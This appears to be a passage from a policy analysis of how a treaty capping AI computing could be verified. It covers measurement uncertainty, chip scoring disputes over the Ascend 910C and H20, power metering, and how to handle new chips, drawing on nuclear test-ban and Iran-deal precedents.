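Negotiators would still have to choose which part of the range the limit applies to. If it applied to the middle, a party running exactly at its allowance would appear to exceed it about half the time, even if the estimates were unbiased. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and an AI agreement would need a similar tolerance.

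A limit on the top of the estimated range would reward openness. At Horinger, Huawei could lower the top from 294,000 to 113,000 H100e by letting inspectors confirm that the chips are Ascends. The burden would fall mainly on Chinese operators, who disclose less, and Beijing might reasonably object that it had to give up computing because inspectors didn't know which chips it was using.

Officials can also misuse an uncertainty range, as they did with the test ban in the 1980s, when they told Congress that a factor-of-two uncertainty meant a test measured at 150 kilotons could have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test would have had less than a one in 40 chance of appearing to be within the limit, so the Soviet Union could not have relied on measurement error to hide one.

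Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a party drawing twice its permitted load would have about a one in 250 chance of appearing to comply. Combining independent methods reduces random error. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that three such methods, each with a factor-of-two uncertainty, have a combined uncertainty of a factor of 1.5.

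Uncertainty about chip types is different, because the operator knows which chips it uses. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a party could exploit a systematic error if the other side did not recognise it. An undetected switch from Ascends to Blackwells would cause this kind of error, and averaging over meters, sites or satellite images would not remove it.

### Disputes over precision and utilisation

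The 910C counts as 0.79 H100e in 16-bit arithmetic, about 0.76 in INT8 and only 0.39 in FP8 training. Under a 300,000 H100e cap, the 16-bit score would let China run 380,000 of these chips on 630 MW, while the FP8 score would let it run about 760,000 on 1,260 MW. American negotiators would favour the higher score and Chinese negotiators the lower one.

A fixed rule could settle this better than a measurement. A treaty could copy the US export rules and count whichever format gives a chip the highest TPP. This would overstate what the 910C delivers in FP8 training, but anybody could apply the rule, and it wouldn't depend on the chip's workload. Using a range from 0.39 to 0.79 would only postpone the dispute, because a limit on its upper end amounts to the same rule.

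Peak speed is also easier to defend than real output as the basis for the table. The two sides' utilisation in training may differ by a third or more, but it depends on the model, the software and the engineers' skill, and each party would argue that its own was low. Peak speed changes only when the hardware does. Inspectors could check it with a simple test, such as multiplying large blocks of numbers that fit on one chip, which depends far less on software and networks than a full training run. However, the party with better software would get more useful work out of the same allowance, and the parties could not settle by measurement whether that is fair.

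Neither dispute would affect inspections of chip types or limits on the number of chips, because inspectors can identify and count 910Cs whatever format they run in and however heavily they are used. The disputes would most affect calibration with a realistic workload, because someone has to choose the model, the precision and the software. Calibration is better suited to measuring how much power a system draws, which the parties need for the electricity check, than to deciding how much computing a chip should count for.

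### New chips

A table of chip scores goes out of date whenever a company releases a new chip. The simplest safeguard is to treat any unlisted chip as equal to the best one on the list until inspectors have tested it, both when scoring it and when assuming its efficiency for the electricity check. Owners of weaker chips would then want them tested quickly, but owners of chips better than any on the list would want to delay. The agreement would therefore also need a testing deadline or a ban on unlisted chips, much like the rule that at first let Iran run only IR-1 centrifuges in its main enrichment plant.

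The licensing rule for the H200 covers part of the procedure for American chips by requiring a stated peak power and independent tests. Ascend chips have no equivalent that both governments recognise.

An agreement would need to set each chip's power figure as carefully as its performance score. Estimates for the Ascend 950DT range from 0.6 to almost 1.6 kW per chip. If the agreement assumed 1.78 kW, the highest estimate plus power for other equipment, a state allowed 300,000 H100e could have about 590,000 of these chips, with an expected load of about 1,050 MW. If the chips drew half as much, the state could use more than 500 MW for undeclared hardware, enough to run Blackwells equivalent to about 650,000 H100e. Metering a working system, as the Iran deal planned to do with centrifuge cascades, would close most of the gap between assumed and actual power.

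A cap on computing doesn't loosen as chips become more efficient, but inspectors would have to lower the expected loads as operators replaced old hardware.

Designers would also adapt to whatever the table measures, as Nvidia did with the H20. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s would count as only 224,000 H100e, well inside the cap. They would have about 6 million TB/s of total memory bandwidth, five times that of the 380,000 Ascends China could run instead. The H20s would therefore be the better use of the allowance for inference that depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The American licence rule of January 2026 already limits both memory bandwidth and TPP, and a treaty table could do the same. The parties would then have to agree on another number, and each would want the one that made its own chips look weaker.
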